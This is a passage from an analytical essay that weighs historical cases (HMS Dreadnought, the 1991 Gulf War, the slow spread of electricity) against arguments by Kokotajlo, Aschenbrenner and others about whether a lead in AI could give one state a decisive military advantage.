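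Cheap weapons such as mines and torpedoes were part of the reason. A single mine sank the two-year-old British dreadnought *Audacious* in October 1914. At Jutland the British commander turned his fleet away from a torpedo attack and lost contact with the enemy. *Dreadnought*'s best-known success in the war was ramming and sinking a submarine. CSIS's *Why the Golden Fleet Will Sail*, an American think tank's article about a new class of battleship, describes the switch to dreadnoughts as a contentious trade-off between firepower and rising costs.

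### Revolution or gradual change

Historians disagree about whether Fisher thought battleships were the future, though none of those discussed here denies that *Dreadnought* was much better than earlier ones. In the older account, associated with Arthur Marder, Fisher saw the danger from Germany and answered it with a revolutionary battleship. Jon Sumida argued in the 1980s that Fisher was at least as concerned with saving money, and that he really wanted fast battlecruisers, so *Dreadnought* was something of a compromise. Nicholas Lambert went further, arguing that Fisher's revolution was a plan to defend Britain with submarines and torpedo boats and to protect the empire's trade with battlecruisers, and that *Dreadnought* was a side issue. Matthew Seligmann and others have since disputed Lambert's account.

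The parts of the ship had developed gradually. Heavy guns had been getting more accurate for years, and the secondary guns of British battleships had grown from 6-inch to 9.2-inch in the Lord Nelsons. *Engines of Power* attributes the crucial advance in dreadnoughts to electricity, because electrical communications and range finders let one control position direct heavy guns at long range. It also counts the steam turbine among the inventions that made electric power widely available, and Charles Parsons built his first turbine, in 1884, to drive a generator. The naval analyst Karl Lautenschläger, quoted in an earlier version of *Engines of Power*, says that a pre-dreadnought's guns operated independently while a dreadnought's big guns worked as "a single system".

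That describes the later dreadnoughts better than the first one. In 1906 *Dreadnought* could send ranges to its turrets electrically, but each turret still aimed its own guns. The Royal Navy tried a central sight that aimed and fired all the guns together in the battleship *Neptune*, which entered service in 1911. Most of the navy's dreadnoughts still lacked one when war broke out.

Both sides of the AI debate can therefore cite the ship. An AI-risk writer can count from the start of construction and say that Britain devalued the world's battle fleets in 14 months. A defence analyst can count from the electric dynamo of 1866 and say that electrification took 40 years to produce this result and was still incomplete in 1914. Both timelines are accurate, and together they show that a general-purpose technology can spread slowly for decades and then quickly change the military balance when somebody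 combines enough of its products in one weapon. Slow adoption of AI across most of a military would not rule out a similar surprise.

### Leads in ships and leads in years

Kokotajlo used warships to support his argument that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points since the Industrial Revolution. He reasoned that if AI makes progress 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be enough, and if it makes progress 100 times faster, about four months would be. Britain's lead in 1906 was 34 months, about a tenth of what he thought necessary at the old pace, so its failure to dominate Germany is not evidence for or against his claim.

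He also argued that the leading AI project could keep such a lead by hoarding its inventions, but he withdrew this argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds ten a year, the company is three years ahead. If the rival starts finding 100 a year, the same 30 ideas put the company less than four months ahead. He still thought a company could gain a decisive lead if, for example, it made about 30 per cent of all relevant progress.

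The Anglo-German race followed this pattern. Germany commissioned its first dreadnought 34 months after Britain's first. It commissioned its fifteenth in August 1914, about 21 months after Britain's fifteenth. Over the same period, Britain's lead grew from two or three ships to seven.

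## The Gulf War: how many years of technological lead decide a war

Aschenbrenner reasons about leads much as Kokotajlo does, but he bases his estimate of how large a lead is decisive on the Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. *The Victor* (Jamieson, 2015), a history for the US Air Force, dates the war that followed from 17 January to 28 February 1991. A coalition of the United States and 38 other countries bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks, then drove it out of Kuwait in a four-day ground campaign.

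The argument in *Situational Awareness* runs as follows:

1. The coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and better tank sights, but nothing "godlike".
2. With that lead, it destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours and lost only 292 people.
3. If superintelligence packed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one, two or three years could be just as decisive.

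Aschenbrenner adds that a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly. Others had used the Gulf War as a yardstick before him. Collins (1992), in *Desert Storm and the Lessons of Learning*, expected the war to rank with Munich and Vietnam as a source of lessons for policymakers, and American planners measured their forces against it throughout the 1990s.

### Checking the figures

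Most of Aschenbrenner's numbers are fairly accurate. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) counts 240 coalition dead among 795,000 troops. Aschenbrenner's higher figure may include accidental deaths. The coalition lost about one soldier in 2,700 by Aschenbrenner's count and about one in 3,300 by Biddle's.

Aschenbrenner says Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and the coalition lost 31. According to Biddle, bombing destroyed roughly 48 per cent of Iraq's tanks and left about 2,000, which implies that Iraq started with about 3,850 and lost about 1,850 from the air. VII Corps, which made the main ground attack, destroyed up to 1,350 more, so a total above 3,000 is plausible. The corps lost at most 36 armoured vehicles of all types to enemy fire. Aschenbrenner's range of 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead is harder to check, because nobody knows how many Iraqi soldiers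 were there.

He is probably wrong that the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers. Grant (1991), a military analyst writing in the *Los Angeles Times* days after the fighting stopped, also thought the two forces were equal in size. Later estimates of Iraqi strength were lower, and Biddle says the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis overall, though not in several of the most important battles.

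The 20-to-30-year lead matters most for AI, but Aschenbrenner does not explain where the figure comes from. Iraq's best tank, the T-72, entered Soviet service in the early 1970s, and the American M1A1 followed in the mid-1980s, little more than ten years later. The two US Marine divisions attacked mainly with M60A1 tanks from the 1960s. The coalition was further ahead in aircraft and sensors, but it also used plenty of old equipment in the air. Only about 8 per cent of the bombs were guided, according to Tsukamoto's paper for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies.

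A real lead nearer 10 years than 30 could strengthen Aschenbrenner's case, but only if the lead in technology caused the result. A smaller AI lead would then be enough to repeat it.

### Technology and Iraqi mistakes

Nearly everyone had expected the coalition to win, so Biddle thinks the surprise was how few people it lost. Its loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, itself a rout, and less than a twentieth of Germany's in its conquests of Poland and France. Even the most accurate published prewar forecast of coalition casualties was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten.

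He argues that neither technology nor Iraqi weakness can explain this alone. Many Iraqis could still fight after the bombing. The Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, lost less than 24 per cent of its tanks to air attack, and at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles then resisted VII Corps, more than the whole Israeli army had in 1967. Better tanks are not enough of an explanation, because the Marines lost fewer tanks than the army did, even though their M60A1s lacked the M1A1's armour, larger gun and thermal sights (which detect heat, and so work at night and through dust). Iraqi incompetence is not enough either, because other badly outclassed armies, such as the Italians in North Africa in 1941, inflicted far higher losses on their attackers.

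Biddle's main example is the battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map. On the afternoon of 26 February, part of an American armoured cavalry regiment ran into a Republican Guard brigade during a sandstorm. The leading troop, with 9 M1 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles, destroyed 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Over the whole battle, the Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one Bradley and one of its crew to Iraqi fire.

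The Iraqis stayed and fought, firing back as American tanks drove past them and counterattacking after dark. But they had made several basic mistakes. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground and hiding the soil, as Western crews do. The sand marked each position on the flat desert and gave no protection. American crews saw shells go through the sand and the vehicle behind it and continue into the distance. The Iraqis had also laid almost no mines, and their forward observers sent no warning.

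These mistakes let the Americans exploit their technology. Their thermal sights could find a tank behind a heap of sand at 2,000 metres in a storm, but could not have seen one below ground level. Air power helped less directly, by teaching Iraqi crews over weeks of bombing to stay out of their vehicles, which attracted aircraft. Some crews seem to have mistaken the first American tank shells for another air raid and run to their shelters. With a warning, they could have been in their tanks when the Americans arrived.

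Biddle tested this explanation with computer simulations of the battle, which the Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had run with one or more conditions changed.

| American technology and skill | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning only | 5 |
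| As in the real battle | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| Full technology, but a strung-out advance | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

The fourth row counts most against Aschenbrenner's argument. Each side had the weapons it used in the real battle, but the Americans lost most of their force and destroyed only about 30 Iraqi vehicles. Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but does little to change the result when two equally skilled armies fight.

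The second and third rows, however, support Aschenbrenner's argument, because correcting only one of the two mistakes barely helped the Iraqis. The simulation also assumed that they otherwise fought as well as Americans, which they certainly did not. So a defender facing 1991 technology had to be almost perfect, and Biddle's results suggest that each advance in the attacker's weapons leaves less room for error. An army facing weapons several decades ahead of its own might not know what counts as a mistake until it had made one, as happened to the Aztecs when they faced cavalry.

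### Biddle's critics

Several scholars thought Biddle had undervalued technology. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, summarises and answers three of their papers.

Daryl Press argued that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have won the war alone. At Burqan, Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi counterattack without loss, which suggested that skill was enough. Technology seemed to be enough at Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks could not stop the M1A1 even at short range, where thermal sights mattered less. Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan had the easier job of defending. He also pointed out that at least 76 T-72s at Wadi al-Batin scored no more than 11 hits in total, yet the Iraqis still destroyed four of the supposedly near-invulnerable M1A1s by hitting them from the side or rear.

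Biddle's replies on the two battles are convincing, but he and Press were partly answering different questions. Press asked why the war was one-sided, while Biddle asked why coalition losses were a tenth of those in earlier one-sided wars. Press's question matters more for AI, because a state could dominate its rivals while losing as many soldiers as Israel did in 1967. But his answer is a problem for Aschenbrenner. If skill alone would have produced a rout, the war is not evidence that a technological lead was necessary, and Aschenbrenner would need other evidence that such a lead is enough.

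Other critics gave the credit to aircraft. Thomas Keaney argued that bombing had left the Iraqis unwilling or unable to respond, and Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts argued that it had left them blind and pinned down. Lewis, in *The Persian Gulf War*, later wrote that air power won the war. Biddle answered that the supposedly blind and immobile Iraqis had moved about five divisions into the path of VII Corps after the ground attack began, and that they had fought almost as badly against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, also rejected the view that aircraft deserved the credit. He credited the training and equipment of the American and British ground troops, along with Iraq's bad timing in invading Kuwait.

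Biddle suspected that Iraqi soldiers with American equipment would have lost just as badly, so the coalition may not have needed a technological lead at all. But he conceded that "gross inferiority" in technology would surely be disabling, and that an Iraqi army from 2091 would not lose to an American army with the weapons of 1991. He and Aschenbrenner therefore agree that a large enough lead wins regardless of skill. They disagree about whether the lead in 1991 was that large, and the war does not show whether the threshold is 30, 50 or 100 years.

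AI may supply some of the skill that decides a war. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues that human skill will matter more as armies adopt AI and autonomous weapons, and points out that less advanced forces have often beaten better-equipped ones, as Germany did in France in 1940. This is plausible for weapons that people still have to command and maintain, but it assumes that the skill must be human. A superintelligence that planned the attack and controlled the weapons could supply the attacker's skill as well as its technology, and could search for the defender's mistakes. A weaker AI on the other side could at least remind a crew to dig a hole and post a lookout. The gap between two great powers might then depend less on better weapons than on whose AI made fewer mistakes.

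### From a lead in AI to a lead in weapons

Tsukamoto says that the main technologies behind the American success in 1991 were new to large-scale war but dated from the Cold War and were already in service. By contrast, a state with a lead in superintelligence would first have to turn it into weapons. A simple calculation can show how much that matters.

A technology-year is the military progress made in one ordinary year. Suppose that each side normally gains one technology-year per calendar year, but that the leader gets superintelligence in year 0 and gains *a* technology-years per year from then on. The follower gets superintelligence in year *L* and then gains technology-years at the same rate. Both sides take *D* years to field new technology.

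1. Until year *D*, both sides are fielding designs from before year 0, so their forces are equal.
2. From year *D* to year *D* + *L*, the leader fields *a* technology-years of progress each year and the follower fields one. The gap grows by *a* − 1 each year.
3. In year *D* + *L*, the follower's own faster designs start to arrive. The gap has reached (*a* − 1)*L* and stops growing.

With *a* = 10, *L* = 2 and *D* = 5, the gap is zero until year 5 and reaches 18 technology-years in year 7. If the two sides have different fielding lags, *D*₁ for the leader and *D*₂ for the follower, the final gap is

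(*a* − 1)*L* − *a*(*D*₁ − *D*₂).

The table keeps *a* at 10.

| Lead, years | Leader's fielding lag | Follower's fielding lag | Final gap, technology-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 27 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | −2 |

Of Aschenbrenner's three leads, only the three-year one falls within his range of 20 to 30 years. A two-year lead comes close, but a one-year lead gives only nine technology-years. Raising that to 20 would require progress at 21 times the normal rate, whereas a century of progress in slightly less than a decade is only a little over ten times the normal rate. His claim about a lead of months requires even faster progress, 41 times the normal rate for a six-month lead.

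The last two rows show how much a slow military could lose. At ten times the normal pace, the leader loses ten technology-years for each extra year it takes to field its designs. Fielding them also takes more than manufacturing. According to *Air Power Promises*, the historian Eliot Cohen thought the Gulf War pointed to a revolution in warfare that would happen only if armed forces also changed their organisation and methods. Crews would need training too. The Americans at 73 Easting hit with 85 per cent of their shots, using tanks they knew well. If a new generation of weapons arrived every year, no crew would have that much practice, though crews would need less if AI did the aiming.

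Even when the lags are equal, the rival has five years to copy the technology, negotiate or attack, and Aschenbrenner takes all three seriously. He thinks someone could explain the key algorithms in an hour-long call, and that a spy might steal a finished AI model outright. If theft cut the lead from two years to six months, the gap would fall from 18 technology-years to 4.5, less than half the difference between a T-72 and an M1A1. He wants the leader to offer China a deal once it is clear who will win. He also expects a strong temptation to strike the other side's computing centres before that side's lead becomes permanent. The leader would also lose five of its 18 technology-years if it stopped for six months to make its AI safe, as he says it might have to.

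Adaptation would also reduce the advantage. In 1996 the strategist Colin Gray doubted that the American advantage of the Gulf War would last (Wirtz 2025, *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*). He expected opponents to abandon the way of fighting that had lost them the war. He also expected the technology to spread, especially because it came largely from commercial firms, and thought that armies dependent on information would be vulnerable when they lost it. These changes take time, so a leader who moved ten times faster might stay ahead of them. But an opponent does not have to match every new weapon. Wirtz quotes an estimate that ten drones at $500 each can immobilise a $10 million Russian tank.

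Aschenbrenner could answer that the fielding lag would shrink, because he expects robot factories to multiply quickly and build weapons in enormous numbers. He also suggests that the first superintelligences might shut down a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had deployed new weapons, which would make *D* close to zero for that kind of attack. A military can also benefit from new technology before it has replaced all its old equipment. The Marines attacked in old tanks, but American aircraft had already driven many Iraqi crews out of theirs.

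### A rival with nuclear weapons

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could destroy its army without risking the loss of a city. The coalition also wanted only to free Kuwait. It succeeded, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power and obstructed the United Nations inspectors sent to find and destroy his remaining chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. Even after one of the most one-sided victories in modern history, the coalition did not control Iraq's government, so it fell far short of what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

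Aschenbrenner also claims that a lead in superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. He imagines sensors that could find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that could sabotage missiles on the ground, and thousands of interceptors for each missile launched. Some of this may become possible, but the Gulf War is not evidence for it. If anything, the war is evidence against it, since coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers with few if any confirmed successes.

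His more recent example is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when, by his figures, Israel and its allies intercepted 99 per cent of 300 missiles. That was a great success against conventional warheads, but at the same rate three of 300 nuclear missiles would get through.

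## Electricity: broad effects that took decades

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a lead in AI becoming a lead in weapons within a few years. Defence analysts who compare AI to electricity think this step usually takes decades. Their main evidence is the history of the dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current. The dynamo dates from 1866, and by 1900 far-sighted engineers expected electricity to transform factories, shops and homes. But American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s, and armed forces were still finding major uses for it in the 1940s.

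### Why factories waited

Most of the delay came from the complementary changes that a general-purpose technology needs. Electric motors, for example, needed machine tools and buildings designed to suit them.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how American factories worked before electricity. In most of them, a single water wheel or steam engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Managers had to line up the machines parallel to the shafts, even if the work would have flowed better in another order.

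Electric power arrived in three stages:

1. From 1883, some owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms.
2. From the 1890s, others divided their machines into groups and gave each group a shorter shaft and its own motor.
3. Mainly in the 1920s, firms gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement that engineers called unit drive.

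Only unit drive got rid of the shafts. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories, because the walls no longer had to support heavy machinery overhead. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them and alter one department without stopping the others. These changes were worth much more than the fuel savings. The table combines Devine's productivity figures with two economic historians' estimates of how much factory machinery ran on electric motors.

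| Year | Share of factory power from electric motors | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28 per cent in the 20 years to 1919, during which most of the switch to motors took place. It rose by 72 per cent in the next ten years, as factories changed their layout.

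Paul David (1990) wrote the best-known study of this delay. The economist Robert Solow had joked in the 1980s that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, by David and Gavin Wright (2003), attributes the delay mostly to old factories that still worked. Scrapping a working steam-powered plant was unprofitable, so firms did not adopt unit drive until they put up new buildings, which they did in large numbers in the 1920s. Electricity from the power companies had also become much cheaper from about 1914.

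Armed forces also have old equipment that still works, but a military that feels threatened has more reason to replace it quickly than a factory owner had to replace a steam engine. The owner lost some profit by keeping the engine for another ten years, whereas a state that falls ten years behind a hostile neighbour may lose a war. Admiral Fisher, for example, replaced old British battleships before they wore out.

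Electricity was also not the only cause of the surge in the 1920s. David and Wright attribute a large part of it to the end of mass immigration from Europe. By their figures, industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier, which gave employers a reason to hire more carefully and keep experienced workers. In *Computer And Dynamo*, an earlier version of the study, David (1989) stressed that such transitions depend on circumstances and on the path that led to them. He was explaining why one country took so long, so 40 years is not a general rule for how long such transitions take.

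Some economists doubt that the pattern is general. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared the United States with Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The four other countries took up electricity along similar paths, but productivity growth between the wars sped up in Britain and Japan, sped up and then stalled in France, and showed no clear change in Germany. Britain's gains also came earlier than the theory implies, since in the early 1920s its factories used only about as much electricity per worker as American ones had in 1907. Across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, the correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in output per worker was only 0.22, which means that differences in one account for about 5 per cent of the differences in the other.

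Ristuccia and Solomou also report a survey of eleven published lists of general-purpose technologies. Only steam, electricity and information technology appeared on all of them. David and Wright, who helped to popularise the idea of general-purpose technologies, worried that it was "getting out of hand". The American record is good evidence that a very useful technology can take decades to pay off, but weaker evidence that every such technology will, particularly in countries that start late and can build the new kind of factory straight away.

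### From factories to armed forces

Horowitz calls AI an enabler, meaning a technology that improves many others and has no single purpose. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he notes that much the same image-recognition software can label holiday photographs and search video from military drones. He expects AI to steer vehicles, interpret information and help commanders manage battles. He argues that its effect on the balance of power will depend mostly on how armed forces use it. In the mid-nineteenth century, European countries all got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move armies quickly.

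Ding and Dafoe turn the comparison into a theory in *Engines of Power*. They treat the branches and units of a military like industries in an economy, each of which has to find its own uses for a new technology and adapt to it. From this they derive the three features of a general-purpose military transformation, and they look for each in the history of electricity through the First World War and somewhat beyond.

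They expect the effects to be broad, whereas people at the time expected something narrower from electricity, a weapon that would win wars. In 1889 a trade journal imagined engines that would give soldiers electric shocks "of infinite variety". In 1896 another writer predicted revolutionary electric rays, and in 1911 a magazine described the war of 1950, in which invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from a distance. None of this happened. Armed forces used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns, and later for centralised fire control in the dreadnoughts. Some of these uses mattered a great deal. In the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German submarines, and British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, a German offer of alliance to Mexico that helped bring the United States into the war.

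The failed predictions are a reason to be wary of thinking of military AI mainly as killer robots. But predictions of a superweapon are sometimes right. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914.

The second feature is electricity's indirect effect on military power through industry. Electric motors made mass production easier, and by the First World War armies depended on factories that could make huge numbers of identical weapons. The American government restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial areas so that arms factories would have enough. In the Second World War the United States built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany together. Ding and Dafoe also cite a study by Michael Beckley of hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, which found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively,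 apart from any advantage they got from having larger economies. Neither finding shows how much of the advantage came from electricity. The United States would have built more aircraft than Germany with almost any source of power, because its economy was much bigger.

The third feature is delay. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but did not fully integrate it for another 15 years. Senior officers opposed it because they thought it threatened their authority aboard ship. Armies and navies also had trouble finding electricians. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills could earn $100. Even the leading militaries relied on volunteers from civilian life to maintain their electrical equipment.

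Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity with the submarine, a narrow technology that they think armed forces absorbed much faster. But the dates they give suggest that the two took fairly similar lengths of time.

| | Radio in navies | Radio in air forces | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in service | 1900 (Britain) | 1916–18 | 1900 (United States) |
| Widely adopted | 1914 (Britain, still "patchy") | 1938 (Germany) | 1913 (all leading navies) |
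| Years between | 14 | About 20 | 13 |

Radio at sea took a year longer than the submarine. Electricity's delay looks much longer because Ding and Dafoe count from the basic inventions, the dynamo of 1866 and Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of radio waves in 1888, but count submarines from the first modern one in 1900. A hand-cranked submarine had already sunk a warship in 1864, during the American Civil War. Counted from then to 1913, the submarine's delay is 49 years, compared with 48 from the dynamo to the British naval radio network of 1914.

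Some military uses of electricity came very early. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War of the 1850s, before anyone had a practical dynamo, and the Royal Navy was firing guns electrically in the early 1870s. But important new uses of electricity, including radar, kept appearing for decades, whereas most of the submarine's effects on war had appeared once navies learned to use it. This difference supports the claim that a general-purpose technology changes war over a long period, but not the stronger claim that each use will be slow to arrive.

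### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe also consider which militaries gain most from a general-purpose technology. They argue that the civilian economy has many more uses for it than the armed forces do, so the civilian economy attracts most of the money and talent. A military therefore has to follow civilian practice. The US Army learned this when it electrified its coastal forts. It preferred direct current, while civilian power companies were changing to alternating current. The cost of keeping separate systems mounted until the army adopted the civilian standard.

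If that is right, militaries with a strong civilian electrical industry behind them should have done better at using electricity. Ding and Dafoe test this by comparing Britain and Russia. Russia did much worse, but it was also poorer, and its officers may have been more resistant to new ideas. So they also compare how the two countries did with submarines, a new naval technology from the same period that had almost no civilian uses. If Russia was just as far behind in submarines, poverty or conservatism could explain both failures. A smaller gap would suggest that Russia lacked something that electricity needed and submarines did not.

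Russia's electrical industry was weak. The country's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. It had no leading electrical companies and bought essential parts, such as high-voltage transformers, abroad. Its military tried hard to make up for this by training scientists, subsidising firms and paying for research, and it built a good school of mine warfare that Japanese officers came to visit. But when the war cut off imports, Russian industry could not make the missing equipment.

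The consequences were worst at Tannenberg in August 1914, when Germany captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. Ding and Dafoe quote two military writers who blame the defeat largely on the "almost total lack of signal communication".

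Russian submarines did better. The navy had 18 when the war began, and the best classes were as good as foreign ones. In 1912 it launched the *Krab*, the world's first minelaying submarine. In the Baltic, one class of Russian submarine sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, compared with 15 sunk by British submarines over the whole war. In the Black Sea, Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships.

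The comparison is ingenious, but the evidence for it is thin. The British submarines in the Baltic were a small detachment far from home, so their record is weak evidence about the whole British submarine force, which was several times larger than Russia's. Submarines were also partly electrical, since they ran on batteries and electric motors under water. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a note that Russia relied on Germany for its submarines' diesel-electric engines. They also claim only that Russia came closer to parity in submarines, which is compatible with a general Russian disadvantage.

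Russia's general backwardness also remains a plausible explanation. A poor country can put its few good engineers into a small programme such as submarines, but it cannot adequately supply millions of soldiers. Russia ran short of rifles and artillery shells in the first year of the war, although neither is a general-purpose technology. The comparison rules out the idea that Russia was bad at all new technology, but it does not show that a weak electrical industry, rather than weak industry in general, held back the army's communications.

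The United States is a harder case for the theory. By Ristuccia and Solomou's figures, American manufacturers used about three times as much electricity per worker as European ones for much of the early twentieth century. If the civilian base were decisive, the US Navy should have been well ahead of the Royal Navy in radio. Yet the British fleet had radio in 1900, while American officers were still resisting it years later. Britain's network was still patchy in 1914, so the two navies may have completed their adoption of radio at about the same time. Even so, America's large civilian advantage had not given its navy a visible lead, though it may have counted for more by the 1940s. In the short run, the attitudes of naval officers seem to have mattered at least as much as the size of the electrical industry.

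### Would AI narrow the gaps between militaries?

Horowitz explains such resistance with adoption capacity theory. The financial cost of an innovation depends on the price of the equipment and on whether commercial firms already make the underlying technology. An innovation is harder for a military to adopt if it changes what the military thinks its main job is, or threatens the people with the highest status, such as fighter pilots in an air force. An expensive innovation that fits existing habits favours rich countries. One that requires a large reorganisation can hurt the strongest military, because it has the most to reorganise and its success gives it little reason to think it needs to.

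He applies this to American programmes of the 2010s. The Pentagon fairly easily adopted software that searches drone video, because this did not threaten anybody important. It did not fund the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot. The navy instead spent its money on a drone that would refuel piloted aircraft.

Horowitz expects the rapid spread of AI to narrow the gaps between many countries, including the United States and China, if militaries can use commercial algorithms. Railways spread fast in the nineteenth century because merchants wanted to move goods, and no army kept an advantage in them for long. AI may spread even more easily, since many developers publish their work and running a trained algorithm takes far less computing power than training it.

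He adds that the most important uses may have no civilian counterpart. A program that coordinates a battle must keep working while an enemy tries to deceive and hack it, a problem most businesses don't face. The computing power needed to train the best algorithms might also be too expensive for all but the richest countries. In that case, a few great powers would pull further ahead of everyone else, although their ranking could change.

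Ding and Dafoe reject the idea that commercial AI would narrow the gaps, which they also find in the work of the political scientist Daniel Drezner. They say a military that downloads an algorithm has not adopted AI, just as one that buys a single dynamo has not electrified. In the formula for the leader's window, *L* + *f*₂ − *f*₁, Horowitz's commercial scenario makes *L*, the leader's head start in having the technology, very small. Ding and Dafoe reply that the fielding lags, *f*₁ and *f*₂, may still differ greatly. If both sides get an algorithm on the same day, but one needs 10 years to put it to use throughout its forces and the other needs 30, the faster one has a window of 20 years.

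Horowitz would accept most of this, since he also thinks that use matters more than possession, but he disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about who will be slow to use AI. Ding and Dafoe expect countries without a broad civilian AI industry to be slow, so they think AI could reinforce the existing order if the strongest militaries also have the strongest industries behind them. Horowitz worries more that the strongest militaries themselves will be slow. The two theories therefore suggest opposite outcomes for the United States, which has both the leading military and one of the two leading AI industries.

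In the history of electricity, Russia's failure fits Ding and Dafoe's theory, and the US Navy's slow adoption of radio fits Horowitz's. A reasonable guess is that a country's civilian industry limits what its military can do with a technology, and the military's organisation determines how quickly it reaches that limit. This would make a levelling effect unlikely for countries with little AI industry of their own. We could infer little from it about the United States and China, which both have large AI industries.

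### What the comparison predicts for AI

If AI follows electricity, its largest military effects should come from many separate improvements to communications, intelligence, logistics and advice to commanders. New weapons would matter less than most people expect, and better factories would matter more. Ding and Dafoe also expect a country with many competent AI engineers to do better than one with a few brilliant researchers, because someone has to adapt general models to thousands of specific military jobs. An AI system that gave its owner a decisive advantage within a few years of its invention would be strong evidence against the comparison.

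Ding and Dafoe are cautious about details. In 1892, an American ordnance engineer wrote that probably nobody at the time of the Civil War had enough imagination to foresee what electricity would do, and they think the same is true of AI today. They recommend deep scepticism towards anyone who claims to know AI's ultimate military uses, and some of that scepticism seems warranted for their own list too.

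Many writers on AI and national security expected large military effects within 10 to 20 years, which Ding and Dafoe consider much too soon. They count the present wave of AI from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, and suggest that on electricity's timetable the gestation period could last until around the 2050s. This estimate depends heavily on which dates are used for the start and end of each technology's gestation period. The table uses two alternative start dates for AI, 2012 and 1958, the year Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simple neural network that was an ancestor of today's systems.

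| Interval for electricity | Years | AI from 2012 | AI from 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamo (1866) to HMS *Dreadnought* (1906) | 40 | 2052 | 1998 |
| Dynamo to the surge in American factories (about 1920) | 54 | 2066 | 2012 |
| Dynamo to the Second World War (about 1940) | 74 | 2086 | 2032 |

The last row uses Ding and Dafoe's own definition, under which a transformation ends when the technology has spread across a wide range of military uses. For electricity, they place this in the Second World War, but they admit that the end is hard to date. Guided weapons, for example, also descend from the electrical inventions of the nineteenth century, but Ding and Dafoe assign them to the later transformation that began with the transistor in the 1940s. Defensible choices of dates can therefore put the end of AI's gestation almost anywhere from the recent past to the 2080s, so electricity gives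 a good reason to expect a delay but a poor way to calculate its length.

Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that they studied only one general-purpose technology in detail, and that some AI systems are autonomous, which electricity never was. Autonomy could matter more than they suggest, because most of the delay in the factories came from the time people needed to work out new layouts, replace old buildings and train workers. A sufficiently capable AI might be able to do the planning and some of the training, which a dynamo could not, though replacing the buildings would still take time.

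Horowitz's forecast covers only narrow AI. He says little about machines that could match or exceed people at everything, except that being first would matter if it let a country lock in its economic or military lead. He thought such AI was unlikely to arrive abruptly, and that one country was unlikely to be far enough ahead to lock in a lead before others caught up. He gives no detailed argument for this, and the history of electricity cannot provide one, because no country ever had electricity to itself.

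## The combustion engine and the computer: slow spread, sudden results

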